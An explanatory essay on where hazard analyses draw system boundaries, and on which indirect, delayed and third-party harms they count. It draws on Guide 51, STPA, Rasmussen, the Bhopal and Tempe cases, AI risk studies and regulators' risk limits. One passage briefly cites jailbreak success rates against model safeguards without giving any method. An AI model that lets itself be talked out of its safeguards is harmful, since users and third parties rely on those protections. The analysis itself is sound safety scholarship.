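# Where hazard analysis stops: indirect, delayed and third-party harms and the system boundary

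## What does a hazard analysis decide when it draws a boundary?

A hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could hurt people or damage things. Engineers usually do it before the system goes into service and repeat it when the system changes. They have analysed nuclear and chemical plants, medical devices and cars this way for decades, and developers of AI systems now do so too. The analysis produces a list of what could go wrong, how likely and how bad each item is, and what the designers will do about it. Design changes, warnings, tests and sometimes a regulator's permission to operate depend on what is on that list.

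Causes have earlier causes and effects have later effects, so an analyst with a limited budget has to stop tracing them somewhere. The system boundary is the line the analyst draws between what they analyse as the system and what they treat as its environment. It determines which injuries count, as well as which parts belong to the system.

Take an invented example. An ambulance service buys software that recommends which ambulance should go to which call. A recommendation goes out to the crew after ten seconds unless the dispatcher changes it. Here are four ways someone could come to harm:

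- The software sends a crew from across town when a nearer one is free, and the caller dies waiting. This harm is direct.
- After a few odd recommendations the dispatcher stops trusting the software and overrides a good one, so another caller waits too long. This harm is indirect, because a person's decision lies between the software and the victim.
- A man with a heart attack gets treatment forty minutes late, goes home, and develops heart failure three years afterwards. This harm is delayed.
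- An ambulance on one of the longer runs hits a cyclist. The cyclist is a third party, someone who neither operates, uses nor bought the software.

The labels overlap. The cyclist's injury is also indirect, because the ambulance driver chose the speed. All four people are harmed because of which ambulance went where, but an analyst could write an orderly hazard analysis that includes only the first.

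### The terms in Guide 51

The vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, in which two international standards bodies instruct committees on how to write safety into their standards. ISO/IEC began a periodical review of the guide in October 2024. Its main terms fit the cyclist's case like this:

| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | The cyclist's case |
|---|---|---|
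| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | A broken leg |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A heavy vehicle moving fast |
| Hazardous situation | A circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard | The cyclist is in a junction on the ambulance's route |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The ambulance enters the junction against a red light |
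| Risk | The combination of how probable the harm is and how severe | How often such injuries happen, and how bad they are |
| Safety | Freedom from risk that is not tolerable | Few enough such injuries for society to accept |

System safety, a separate school of engineering, uses "hazard" to mean a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. The next section covers this definition.

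ISO/IEC define "safe" as protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". People tend to hear it as "protected from all hazards", which ISO/IEC call a misunderstanding. The definition is in some tension with the table's entry for safety, which concerns the risk itself, whether or not anyone has noticed it. In practice the narrower reading applies, because analysts can't compare a risk with a tolerable level before estimating it, and they don't estimate the risk from a hazard they haven't recognised. So an ambulance service could truthfully call its software safe, in this sense, while the software hurts people in a way that no analyst looked for.

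The guide sets a fairly wide scope. Analysts are to identify the likely users "and others affected by the product", which includes the cyclist. They are to cover the product's whole life through to disposal, and foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. A note adds that safety aspects can extend to long-term health consequences, which covers the man with heart failure. But analysts can still narrow this scope. The note does not require them to consider long-term consequences, and a standard may deal only with people, leaving out property and the environment. The step that identifies people also mentions others affected, while the later step that estimates risk mentions only "the affected user group". That is probably loose drafting, but an analyst could cite it to justify listing the cyclist without ever estimating the cyclist's risk.

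### Four choices in one line

When analysts draw a boundary, they choose whose harm counts, how long after the event it counts, whose decisions it can pass through, and which causes to include. They often make all four choices at once without noticing that the choices are separate.

Whose harm a hazard analysis counts depends a good deal on who helps plan it. In STPA, a method that treats safety as a control problem, stakeholders name the losses they want to avoid before the analysis begins (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Management, government regulations or customers may set that list, and third parties such as cyclists rarely take part. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the planning stage for AI determines which impacts are emphasized and which stakeholders are consulted. They cite a standard from the engineering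 body IEEE whose list of stakeholders for autonomous vehicles includes drivers, pedestrians, parking enforcers and disability advocates.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes an STPA-based analysis of trail-recommendation software that deliberately included indirect stakeholders. The analysts identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, some of which they would not otherwise have anticipated. Few teams could give that many hazards serious attention, and the alternative is to shorten the list on purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for the most capable AI models (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), notes that some definitions leave out psychological harm from flattering chatbots in order to concentrate on specific hazards. The paper also raises the question of who gets to decide what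 is left out.

The time limit is easier to miss because the choice of measurement usually sets it. If the ambulance service judges the software by minutes to arrival, it stops observing when the crew reaches the door, and if it counts deaths within thirty days, it stops after a month. Either way, the service records the man with heart failure as a survivor.

An analysis that ends at the recommendation treats the dispatcher's distrust as a staffing matter for the ambulance service, while a wider one examines what in the software produced the distrust. EU law covers almost exactly this system. In the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of examples for the EU's AI Act, software that classifies emergency calls and routes responders counts as high-risk, and so does software that only alerts a human call-taker who keeps the final decision. Software that only transcribes calls on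 bad phone lines and picks out keywords does not count as high-risk. A garbled transcript could also delay an ambulance, so the classification depends on the software's function and leaves out some of the ways the software could harm a patient.

Older engineering habits matter most when analysts look for causes. Many traditional methods start from a component that fails, but harm can also occur when every component works. Suppose the ambulance software is meant to minimise the average response time, and does this very well by keeping every crew in town, away from a village with few calls. Leveson and Thomas collect real cases of this kind. In one, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on ferries, the devices worked as designed and disabled them, and the ferry system stood still until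 enough tow trucks arrived.

A much worse case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the automated driving system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it could not predict her path. It did not register an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back emergency braking for one second, a delay Uber had designed in because of concern about false alarms. The main safeguard in such an emergency was the human operator, whose phone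 was streaming a television show. An analysis limited to malfunctions would have recorded nothing about the automated driving system.

### Leaving a harm out is different from calling it unlikely

ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Put some made-up numbers on the cyclist. The service makes 100,000 runs a year. On one run in fifty there is a cyclist in a junction on the route. In one of a thousand such cases the ambulance enters the junction in the cyclist's path, and one time in four the cyclist can't get clear. That gives

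100,000 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 × 1/4 = 0.5

or one injured cyclist every two years. The service may decide to live with that. But the number exists, and people can argue with it. If the new software lengthens the runs so much that ambulances meet twice as many cyclists, the estimate doubles to one a year and somebody has to decide again.

Now suppose the analysis leaves cyclists outside the boundary. The guide's procedure has four steps: identify the people and the uses, identify the hazards, estimate and evaluate the risk, and reduce it if it is not tolerable. Each step uses the output of the one before, so a harm that is never listed gets no estimate and no safeguard, and is unlikely to be monitored. The service will log response times, since those are in the analysis, and the hospital will log a broken leg, but nobody will connect the two. The total therefore counts the excluded harm as zero,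 a figure that no one would have defended if they had been made to write it down. Few or no recorded accidents may then be mistaken for evidence of low risk, an inference that ISO/IEC specifically warn against.

Nuclear engineers model plant accidents with probabilistic risk assessment, which adds up the estimated frequencies of many accident sequences. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for whatever the model leaves out. Known items may be missing because no method exists for analysing them, because the plant has no earthquake model, or because a team short of resources believes that their contribution is negligible. Other items are missing because nobody has recognised them. In its guidance, the NRC concedes that where methods don't yet exist, the effect on the plant's actual risk cannot be explicitly assessed.

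The NRC accepts two remedies for known omissions. The plant's owner can extend the model or do a bounding analysis, a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the missing item would not matter much. The ambulance service could, for example, count every collision between an ambulance and a cyclist in the city over ten years and attribute all of them to the software. If the total were still small, leaving cyclists out of the detailed model would be defensible, because the exclusion would then rest on an estimate. No such calculation is possible for a harm that nobody has thought of, so the NRC relies on safety margins for those. Leveson and Thomas recommend writing down the losses that the analysis explicitly excludes, which takes less work and would help in either field.

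The EU's AI Act also provides a way to bring excluded harms back into the analysis. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the Act's text on risk management as of July 2026, providers of high-risk systems must evaluate other risks that emerge from the data they gather once a system is on the market. This works only if the data capture the harm, so a provider that collects only response times could miss other kinds of harm.

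### What to analyse, who must act, who pays

Arguments about boundaries tend to confuse three questions: which harms to analyse, who must act on them, and who is liable afterwards. In the Tempe crash, a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk belonged in the analysis because people do cross roads that way. According to the NTSB, both Uber and the city made changes. Uber changed its software to keep its tracking history and to brake to soften a crash it could not avoid. The city added signs and replaced a decorative brick path on the median, which had looked like a walkway, with rocks. On liability, Streetsblog (2019) reported that prosecutors had brought no criminal charges against Uber and that the company had quickly settled with the victim's family. Those legal outcomes would not have helped an engineer decide in 2017 whether to plan for people crossing mid-block.

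A hazard analysis can include harms that the provider has no duty to reduce, so that someone else can act on them. In the European Commission's text, Article 9 of the EU AI Act concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information. (For emergency dispatch software these duties start in December 2027, according to RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*, a vendor's blog post.) This limit makes sense because a software company cannot hire paramedics, and a long list of risks that it can't reduce would obscure the ones it can. How much the rule excludes depends on how one reads "adequate technical information", since a provider can at least warn its customer about nearly anything. But a shortage of crews might well determine whether the software's recommendations kill people, and the ambulance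 service would want to know about that risk because it could do something about the shortage.

Analysts can pass responsibility for a harm to someone else only if they know who that is. Ziosi and colleagues find this hard for general-purpose AI, where one company may build and sell a model and its customers then retrain it for their own uses. They report that there is no standardised way to list what such a system depends on or to divide responsibility where its parts meet. A harm can therefore fall outside every company's boundary.

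Liability can distort the list as well. Companies listed in the United States must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would think important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had disclosed before and after them. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation or damage to the supply of reliable news. Companies have been adding system failures to their filings faster, and the share missing fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. Disclosure of societal harms has hardly improved, and 67 of the 70 since 2024 are missing.

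Companies write securities filings for investors, not as hazard analyses. Allmendinger and colleagues could observe what companies disclosed but not what the incidents cost them, so their explanation, that a harm spread over the whole public rarely gives any one person a claim, is an inference. It fits their findings on fraud. In most of the fraud incidents, a user or an outsider had misused the AI system, for instance to run deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. The losses fell on the people who were deceived, and the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. In 42% of these incidents, the company's filings did not mention that type of risk either before or after the incident.

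## Why do safety engineers stop at what the designer can control?

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that a system is an abstraction, so an analyst can draw its boundary anywhere. She thinks the most useful boundary contains the conditions related to an accident over which the system's designer has some control. Engineers analyse hazards in order to change designs, and designers can't design out something they can't control. Analysts could use other criteria, such as foreseeability, but STPA uses the designer's control.

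The rule goes with a narrower definition of "hazard" than the one in Guide 51. For Leveson a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if it coincides with a particular set of worst-case conditions outside it:

hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

Leveson rejects defining a hazard as a "potential source of harm" because almost every state of a system has that potential. An aircraft in the air could crash, but the designer of an air traffic control system can't keep all the aircraft on the ground. So a hazard has to be a state that the system should never be in, such as two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation. Leveson would also call an aircraft flying too close to a mountain a hazard, whereas people in aviation often use the word for the mountain itself. She chooses the distance because a designer can do something about it.

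### The chemical plant

Leveson's main example is a plant that handles toxic chemicals. People nearby die if the plant releases a chemical, the wind blows towards them, and they are not evacuated in time. Leveson draws the boundary around the plant, which leaves wind, housing and evacuation in the environment, and defines the hazard as an uncontrolled release rather than the death of residents. This is because the plant's designers cannot control the wind, and the local or state government may control both where people live and how well the community prepares for an emergency. The surroundings also change. A company may build a plant far from any town, and people then move closer to be near their jobs or because land beside a smelly plant is cheap.

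The worst-case assumption keeps the residents in the analysis. Their deaths are on the list of losses, and Leveson and Thomas test each proposed hazard by asking whether some environment exists in which it would lead to a loss. On many days the wind would carry the gas over empty fields and a release would hurt nobody, but one day when the wind blows toward the residents is enough to make the release a hazard. The designers therefore can't rely on a favourable wind, or on the fields around the site staying empty after it opens. They don't have to predict the wind or answer for it, but they do have to prevent the release.

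In the ambulance example, exposure was one of the numbers that lowered the estimate to one injured cyclist every two years. A designer who always assumes a crowd downwind can't lower the estimate this way, and will sometimes pay to prevent releases that would have harmed no one. The assumption seems sensible for a plant that will stand for decades while the town grows towards it, but it is harder to defend where exposure is both low and stable.

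The designers' duties also continue after the release. Leveson makes them responsible for giving others the information they need to plan for an emergency. Leveson and Thomas write constraints that apply after a hazard has occurred. For example, if the plant releases toxic chemicals, someone must detect the release and act to limit the loss.

The disaster at Bhopal, India, shows how much can depend on these later duties. In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant there released methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, which the wind carried into the surrounding populated area. By the conservative estimates that Leveson cites, the gas killed 2,000 people, permanently disabled 10,000 and injured 200,000. Staff turned on the warning siren two hours after they detected the leak and, following company policy, turned it off after five minutes. Residents might have ignored it because it sounded twenty to thirty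 times a week for various purposes. Nobody had told them to close their eyes and cover their faces with a wet cloth. Leveson reports that a warning with this advice would have saved many of the people who died, and perhaps most of them. The company could not control the wind, but it controlled the siren and could have given the advice, so even under the control rule, an analyst who stopped at the vent would have drawn the boundary too tightly.

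The worst-case assumption doesn't bring every bystander into the analysis. An ambulance service needs its ambulances on the road, so an ambulance on the road can't be a hazard in Leveson's sense, even with many cyclists nearby. The analysis covers a cyclist only if someone names a state worth preventing, such as "the software sends a crew on a longer run than the call requires". A cyclist in the junction then counts as part of the worst-case environment. If normal operation hurts people and nobody can name a state to avoid, their injuries are on the list of losses without a corresponding hazard.

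### The train door

A component's hazards also depend on what it is part of. Leveson illustrates this with an automatic door:

| Where the door is | Hazard to consider | What the designer must ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | It closes on someone | It does not close while anyone is in the doorway |
| In a building | People cannot get out of a fire | It opens whenever someone asks it to |
| On a train | It opens while the train is moving | It stays closed until the train stops |

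A door that met the building's requirement could still kill passengers on a train. Leveson identifies six hazards for the train door, and two of them create conflicting requirements. The door must not open unless the train is properly aligned with a platform, but passengers must be able to get out between stations in an emergency. Her constraints allow the door to open only at a platform, except in an emergency once the train has stopped. An engineer who studied only the door would have no reason to think of platforms. Leveson concludes that analysts have to identify hazards from the top down, starting with the enclosing system.

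The control rule therefore works for the door's designer only if somebody else has analysed the train. Leveson makes a similar point about the chemical plant, saying that the larger sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people and institutions around it, should also be analysed. That analysis covers land-use zoning, evacuation and medical treatment. The designers of the larger system control the larger hazards and pass some of the work down as safety requirements on the components. Component designers are then responsible for the factors they can control, including those requirements.

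Analysing the larger system can also save money. For example, engineers might control a hazard in a rocket launch by changing the spacecraft, the launch site, the launch procedures or a combination of these. If they look only at the spacecraft, they may have to compromise its design when a change of procedure would have been enough.

When several parties control the same hazard, their actions can conflict. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after an on-board collision avoidance system and an air traffic controller had given the pilots conflicting instructions. Both were meant to keep aircraft apart. An analysis of either one alone could easily have missed the conflict, because it arose between them. Leveson would resolve such conflicts at the next level of control up, perhaps with a rule on which instruction pilots should follow.

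### Rasmussen's levels and stop rules

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the levels between which analysts can pass duties. The government is at the top, followed by regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff, and finally the hazardous physical process. Laws, rules and plans pass down through the levels, while incident reports, safety reviews and work logs pass up. Researchers usually study one level each, with lawyers and political scientists at the top and engineers at the bottom. Rasmussen wanted them to follow one kind of hazard through every level, find all the decision-makers who can affect it, and establish what each is trying to achieve, what each can control, and what each knows about the actual state of things.

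One of his worked examples is an accident in which a tanker truck went off the road, its tank ruptured and oil got into a drinking water supply. The resulting map includes the snow, the narrow road and the design of the tank, as well as the haulage company's schedules, local government's road planning and national transport policy. The people who drank the water were third parties with no connection to the truck. The tank's designer controlled only part of what endangered them, and a planner who had perhaps never thought about tanks controlled another part.

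Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge ferry disaster is a harder case for the control rule. Six different people dealt with the ship's design, the harbours, the cargo, the passenger numbers, the timetable and the running of the ship. Each was trying to keep costs down in their own area, and none could see how their decisions combined with everyone else's. The ferry capsized and 193 people died. Each of the six could have analysed the hazards within their own control and found no problem.

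Investigators face the same question in reverse after an accident, when they trace causes backwards and have to stop somewhere. Rasmussen (1991), in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, called the criterion they use a "stop rule". He argued that it is a pragmatic choice, with ethical and legal implications as well as theoretical ones. Leveson, drawing partly on his work, lists the usual reasons for stopping:

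- The event is of a familiar kind, or departs from a standard, and so seems to explain the accident.
- The investigators run out of information.
- They reach a person, and find it hard to trace causes back through a human decision.
- The answer is politically acceptable, and going further would embarrass someone.
- They have found something that somebody could correct.

Leveson quotes a draft NASA procedure that uses the last of these to define the root cause as the first action or omission along the chain that policy, practice or individual compliance with procedure could have controlled.

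The NASA definition is very like the control rule, but an investigator who follows it stops at one controllable cause, while Leveson wants the analyst to include all the relevant conditions that the designer controls. The history of the DC-10 airliner shows how much the difference can matter. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight near Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed, damaging the control cables. The pilot had trained himself to fly on engine power alone and landed safely. Crash investigators and the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage recommended changes to the aircraft. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, instead blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing it, although the door could look properly shut when it wasn't. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, the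 floor collapsed again, and 346 people died. McDonnell Douglas had controlled the design of the door and the floor throughout, but it had stopped at the cause that was cheapest to fix.

### Dividing up control over an AI system

Several parties usually share control over an AI system. A developer trains a model, a deployer builds it into a product, and a user decides what to ask and what to do with the answer. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three such systems. A Dutch project was designing a statistical model to warn doctors that a premature baby might be developing sepsis. A Canadian project was developing software that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient and injects it without a human decision. In the third case, artists used image generators to make storyboards for videos. For each system, the researchers drew three boundaries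 around different stages, such as preparing the data, building the model and using it. They concluded that STPA transfers to AI with a few adaptations, which they turned into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

They also found a difficulty with the control rule, because developers choose the training data and the structure of the model but don't control, and sometimes don't understand, what the model learns from the data. A boundary drawn around the model therefore encloses something developers only partly control. This still fits Leveson's wording, since she asks for "some control". In practice, developers have to place many of their constraints on what they do control, such as the data going in and the filters around the model.

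Control can also change direction without any change in the software. The sepsis alarm only informs doctors if they are free to ignore it, but the software constrains them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The developer could carefully analyse the alarm as optional advice and then find that the hospital had made acting on it mandatory.

Rismani and colleagues report that the method helps connect a harm with the people who could prevent it. In the sepsis case, they trace a baby's death back to a wrong diagnosis, then to poor control over how doctors use the alarm and when they order a blood test, and then to a doctor who doesn't understand the alarm. Each step helps identify someone who could act. The diagrams also exposed missing feedback. Model developers often use data that another group collected earlier and have no way to report problems back to that group. This is a direct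 example of Rasmussen's warning that no control system performs better than its measuring channel.

The researchers did not compare STPA with another method, so they showed that analysts can use it on AI, but not that it finds more than other methods. They concede that it takes expertise and time, that the results depend on the analysts' values, and that describing a system in terms of control and feedback captures collaboration between people poorly. They did the work in 2022 and 2023, and none of the cases was an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. They predict, but have not shown, that their diagrams will help with agents by showing where people lack control.

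In the storyboard case, the researchers list a video spreading false and harmful information as a hazard, but link it only to losses of quality and reputation. They don't list harm to the people who believe the video as a loss. So even a system boundary wide enough to include a hazard can leave out the people it hurts.

### A component built before its system exists

The train door's designer can ask the train's designer what the door must do, but the developer of a general-purpose model often has nobody to ask, because the products that will contain the model don't exist yet. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two kinds of safety work that have developed on either side of this gap between model and product. Upstream work examines what a model can do in general, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Downstream work is traditional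 safety engineering, which examines a product in the setting where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home has to limit its force when it touches frail people, while in a factory the main safeguard may be a way for maintenance staff to disable it before they start work on it.

The results of upstream work are hard to interpret without context. McDermid and colleagues note that attempts to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards may succeed tens of percent of the time, while downstream engineers might aim for one dangerous failure in a million operations or hours. Whether the first figure is alarming depends on what the model is connected to, and the upstream frameworks they reviewed contained little about that.

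The alternative, analysing a component for every possible use, is difficult. Car engineers call a component analysed this way a "safety element out of context". One of the three had advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear wheels only, or in some other arrangement. They found that covering all the arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

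McDermid and colleagues propose that developers pass down a catalogue of the general ways a model can go wrong, which they call "deviation classes". One such class is distributional shift, where a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Engineers working on a self-driving car would then ask, for example, whether road signs in France and Germany differ enough to send the car along an unsafe path. They also sketch a safety case built from modules, so that an argument about the general model can support an argument about the finished system. They call the deviation classes speculative and leave most of the method to future research.

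The scheme resembles Leveson's passing of duties between levels, but her designers receive requirements from the people responsible for the larger system. Here the deployer receives information about a finished component and has to work out whether it is good enough. If it isn't, the deployer may be able to add a filter or choose another model, but usually can't change how the developer trained this one.

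### Giving control away

How much control the developer keeps depends heavily on whether it releases the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Roughly, control then divides like this:

| What someone could control | Model runs on the developer's servers | Anyone can download the weights |
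|---|---|---|
| Training data and design | Developer | Developer, until release |
| Filters on requests and answers | Developer and deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Monitoring of use | Developer and deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Withdrawing the model | Developer | Nobody, for copies already downloaded |

One objection to the control rule is that designers choose how much control to keep. Taken literally, the rule would let a developer that gives away its model's weights draw a smaller boundary than one that keeps them, and so list fewer hazards for the same model.

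Companies gave up control long before AI, as Leveson's account of Bhopal shows. By 1982 financial pressure had led Union Carbide to give up direct supervision of safety at the plant, although it kept general financial and technical control. To save money, the plant turned off the unit that refrigerated the methyl isocyanate. The operating manual set a maximum of 5°C, but the plant now usually stored the chemical at nearly 20°C. Managers raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C to match, and staff stopped logging the tank temperatures. By the night of the accident, management decisions had left the operators with much less control over the tank than the designers had intended.

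The best reply is to apply the rule while someone still has control. A developer decides whether to release the weights, so the release belongs inside its boundary as an action to analyse. The hazard might be "a model that can help make a biological weapon is in circulation and nobody can restrict its use". Later users become part of the environment, and the developer has to assume the worst case, including that somebody will remove the safeguards, just as the plant's designers could not assume the fields would stay empty. Leveson does not discuss model weights, but this follows from her definitions. The analysis doesn't settle whether releasing a model is a mistake, because the worst-case assumption ignores the benefits of a release and the likelihood of misuse, and the same help may already be available elsewhere.

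A harder objection is that nobody is responsible for a harm that nobody controls, so every party can properly analyse everything it controls and still miss that harm. Leveson's answer is to look to a higher level of control, such as a zoning authority, which can stop people from building houses next to a plant when the plant's designers can't. Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly, including regulation, insurance, the courts and culture, so harms beyond everyone's control become fairly rare.

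But the answer depends on somebody at the higher level having the power and information to act. Leveson herself observes that society's safety controls often evolve without anyone designing them. In the pharmaceutical industry, she writes, each group responds to its own incentives, and the combined result does not necessarily serve the public. Rasmussen wrote that technology was changing faster than management, and management faster than the law, and that regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed rules. He described how lawmakers in the United States had responded by imposing general duties on employers and leaving the details to them, which returns the problem to the companies.

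Moving up a level therefore works well for the gas cloud, because the authority already exists and houses take years to build. No authority can recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the approach works badly there. Regulators can still punish misuse or strengthen defences against it, but the most effective control was the decision whether to release the weights, which only the developer could make.

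## Do bystanders count, and on what terms?

Leveson's chemical plant example includes nearby residents in the analysis because it lists their deaths among the losses. It doesn't settle how much risk the plant may impose on them, or whether a benefit to other people can justify imposing more. Regulators of factories, rockets and drones have set numerical limits on risk, which are usually stricter for bystanders than for people who work with the hazard.

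### Limits for workers and for the public

The best-known British limits come from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 document by the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace safety regulator. Industry uses it widely, according to Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. It divides risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out an activity whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. A broadly acceptable risk usually needs no further action. Between these regions a risk is tolerable as long as the people responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable, a condition that engineers shorten to ALARP. For the risk of death in a year, the lines are:

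| | Worker | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is for people who have a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE calls all these figures guidelines and expects people to apply them with common sense.

Above the upper line, HSE argues that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, so a large benefit to others doesn't justify an exception. Below it, HSE decides mostly by weighing costs and benefits.

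HSE admits that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 construction worker in 21,000 died at work, so the average construction worker ran less than half the risk the limit would allow for a bystander. Public concern often matters more than the limits. Gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about 1 person in 1.5 million a year in the late 1990s, below even the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took enforcement action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

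The gas figure is an average over the whole population of Great Britain. Suppose all the deaths occurred among 1% of that population. Those people would each face a risk of about 1 in 15,000, which HSE would not call broadly acceptable. So an analyst who counts bystanders must still decide which ones to average over.

Limits on individual risk are also of little use for judging the risk of disasters, so HSE has a separate criterion. If an accident at a major industrial site could kill 50 or more people at once, HSE proposes treating a frequency above 1 in 5,000 a year as intolerable.

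American launch rules limit both the individual and the total risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches, and the FAA's *Safety criteria*, as they stood in August 2026, allow a launch only if the risks to the public are low enough:

| Limit for each launch | General public | Neighbouring operations personnel |
|---|---|---|
| Expected casualties, whole group | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
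| Chance that any one person becomes a casualty | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Neighbouring operations personnel are people at the launch site or an adjacent one who are not part of the launch. The FAA's original proposal, published in the Federal Register as *Streamlined Launch and Reentry Licensing Requirements* (2019), still classes them as members of the public. Their individual risk limit is ten times higher than that for other members of the public, the same ratio as between HSE's limits for workers and the public.

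To find the expected number of casualties, an analyst adds up everyone's individual chance of becoming one. If 100 people each faced the maximum individual risk, the total would be

100 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0001

and the operator would have used up the whole collective allowance. Near a town the collective limit therefore decides whether the rocket flies, while the individual limit protects the lone farmhouse that would hardly affect the total.

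Both limits apply to each launch separately. If someone living beside a site with a hundred launches a year were exposed to the individual limit at each one, they would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a casualty each year, even though every launch complied. The totals include only the risks from debris, toxic release and distant blast effects. The FAA decides about any other hazard case by case.

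### Airliners and drones

Designers of airliner systems start with the people on board. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), they classify each failure by its effect on the aeroplane, its occupants or other persons. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. A catastrophic failure, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aeroplane, must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen during the entire service life of all aeroplanes of that type.

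The "other persons" are mainly ground crew. The FAA's examples include a mechanic who gets an electric shock and a door that moves unexpectedly. Two industry associations and the jet maker Gulfstream asked the FAA to replace "persons" with "occupants" in its definition of a hazardous failure. They saw "persons" as an unsubstantiated expansion of the analysis to people who aren't on the aircraft. The FAA refused in the final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), noting that Europe's regulator uses "occupants" but interprets it to include other people where relevant.

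People under the flight path get most of their protection from measures that keep the passengers safe. The FAA's guidance generally treats any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing as catastrophic, whether the aeroplane is over a city or an ocean, so designers can't rate such a failure as less severe because the ground below is empty. The result is close to Leveson's worst-case assumption, though designers don't have to consider the residents to reach it.

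This arrangement fails for a drone, which has nobody on board to protect, so the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, starts with third parties. Its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains a method for assessing medium-risk drone flights, known as SORA, which counts deaths on the ground and in other aircraft. The target on the ground is fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, it is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours, or per billion hours where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. EASA chose these figures so that drones would be no more dangerous to third parties than crewed aviation is.

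A drone operator does get credit for flying over empty ground. The ground risk class depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below, so a flight over a test range needs much less evidence than one over a city. The operator can check the map before each flight, whereas a chemical plant's designers can't count on the surrounding fields staying empty for forty years.

To keep the method simple to apply, SORA excludes environmental damage, loss of privacy, damage to critical infrastructure and gradual harm such as toxic emissions over time. National authorities may consider some of these separately. EASA concentrates on deaths because a death is well defined and almost always reported, whereas countries differ in how they would value a damaged power station. The target also excludes non-fatal injuries, so a drone that blinded a passer-by would not count towards it, although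 measures that prevent deaths will also prevent many injuries.

The target also excludes people who take part in the flight and have given informed consent, though EASA still expects the operator to reduce their risk. The HSE and FAA limits also distinguish people involved with the hazard from people who aren't. But consent only roughly explains this distinction, since someone working at the next launch pad hasn't necessarily agreed to the risk.

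### Three car standards

The main car safety standards cover harm to bystanders, who didn't choose the trip, as well as to occupants, but they differ over which causes and which losses count. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the engineer Philip Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen compare the definitions in three of these standards. They begin with ISO 26262, the 2018 standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons, and a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which means a failure or a departure from what the designers intended.

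ISO 26262 applies when a car hits a cyclist because its steering computer fails. If the steering works exactly as designed and the car still hits the cyclist, there is no malfunction and therefore no hazard as the standard defines it. The standard covers only harm to people, so it excludes damage to a garden wall or the death of a dog, whatever the cause.

Engineers then grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well someone could control it. Koopman and Widen note that control is an awkward criterion for a car with no driver. They also find no explicit requirement to add up the risks from different hazards. In practice, carmakers treat a vehicle as safe once no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk, so a pedestrian could face many small risks whose total nobody has calculated.

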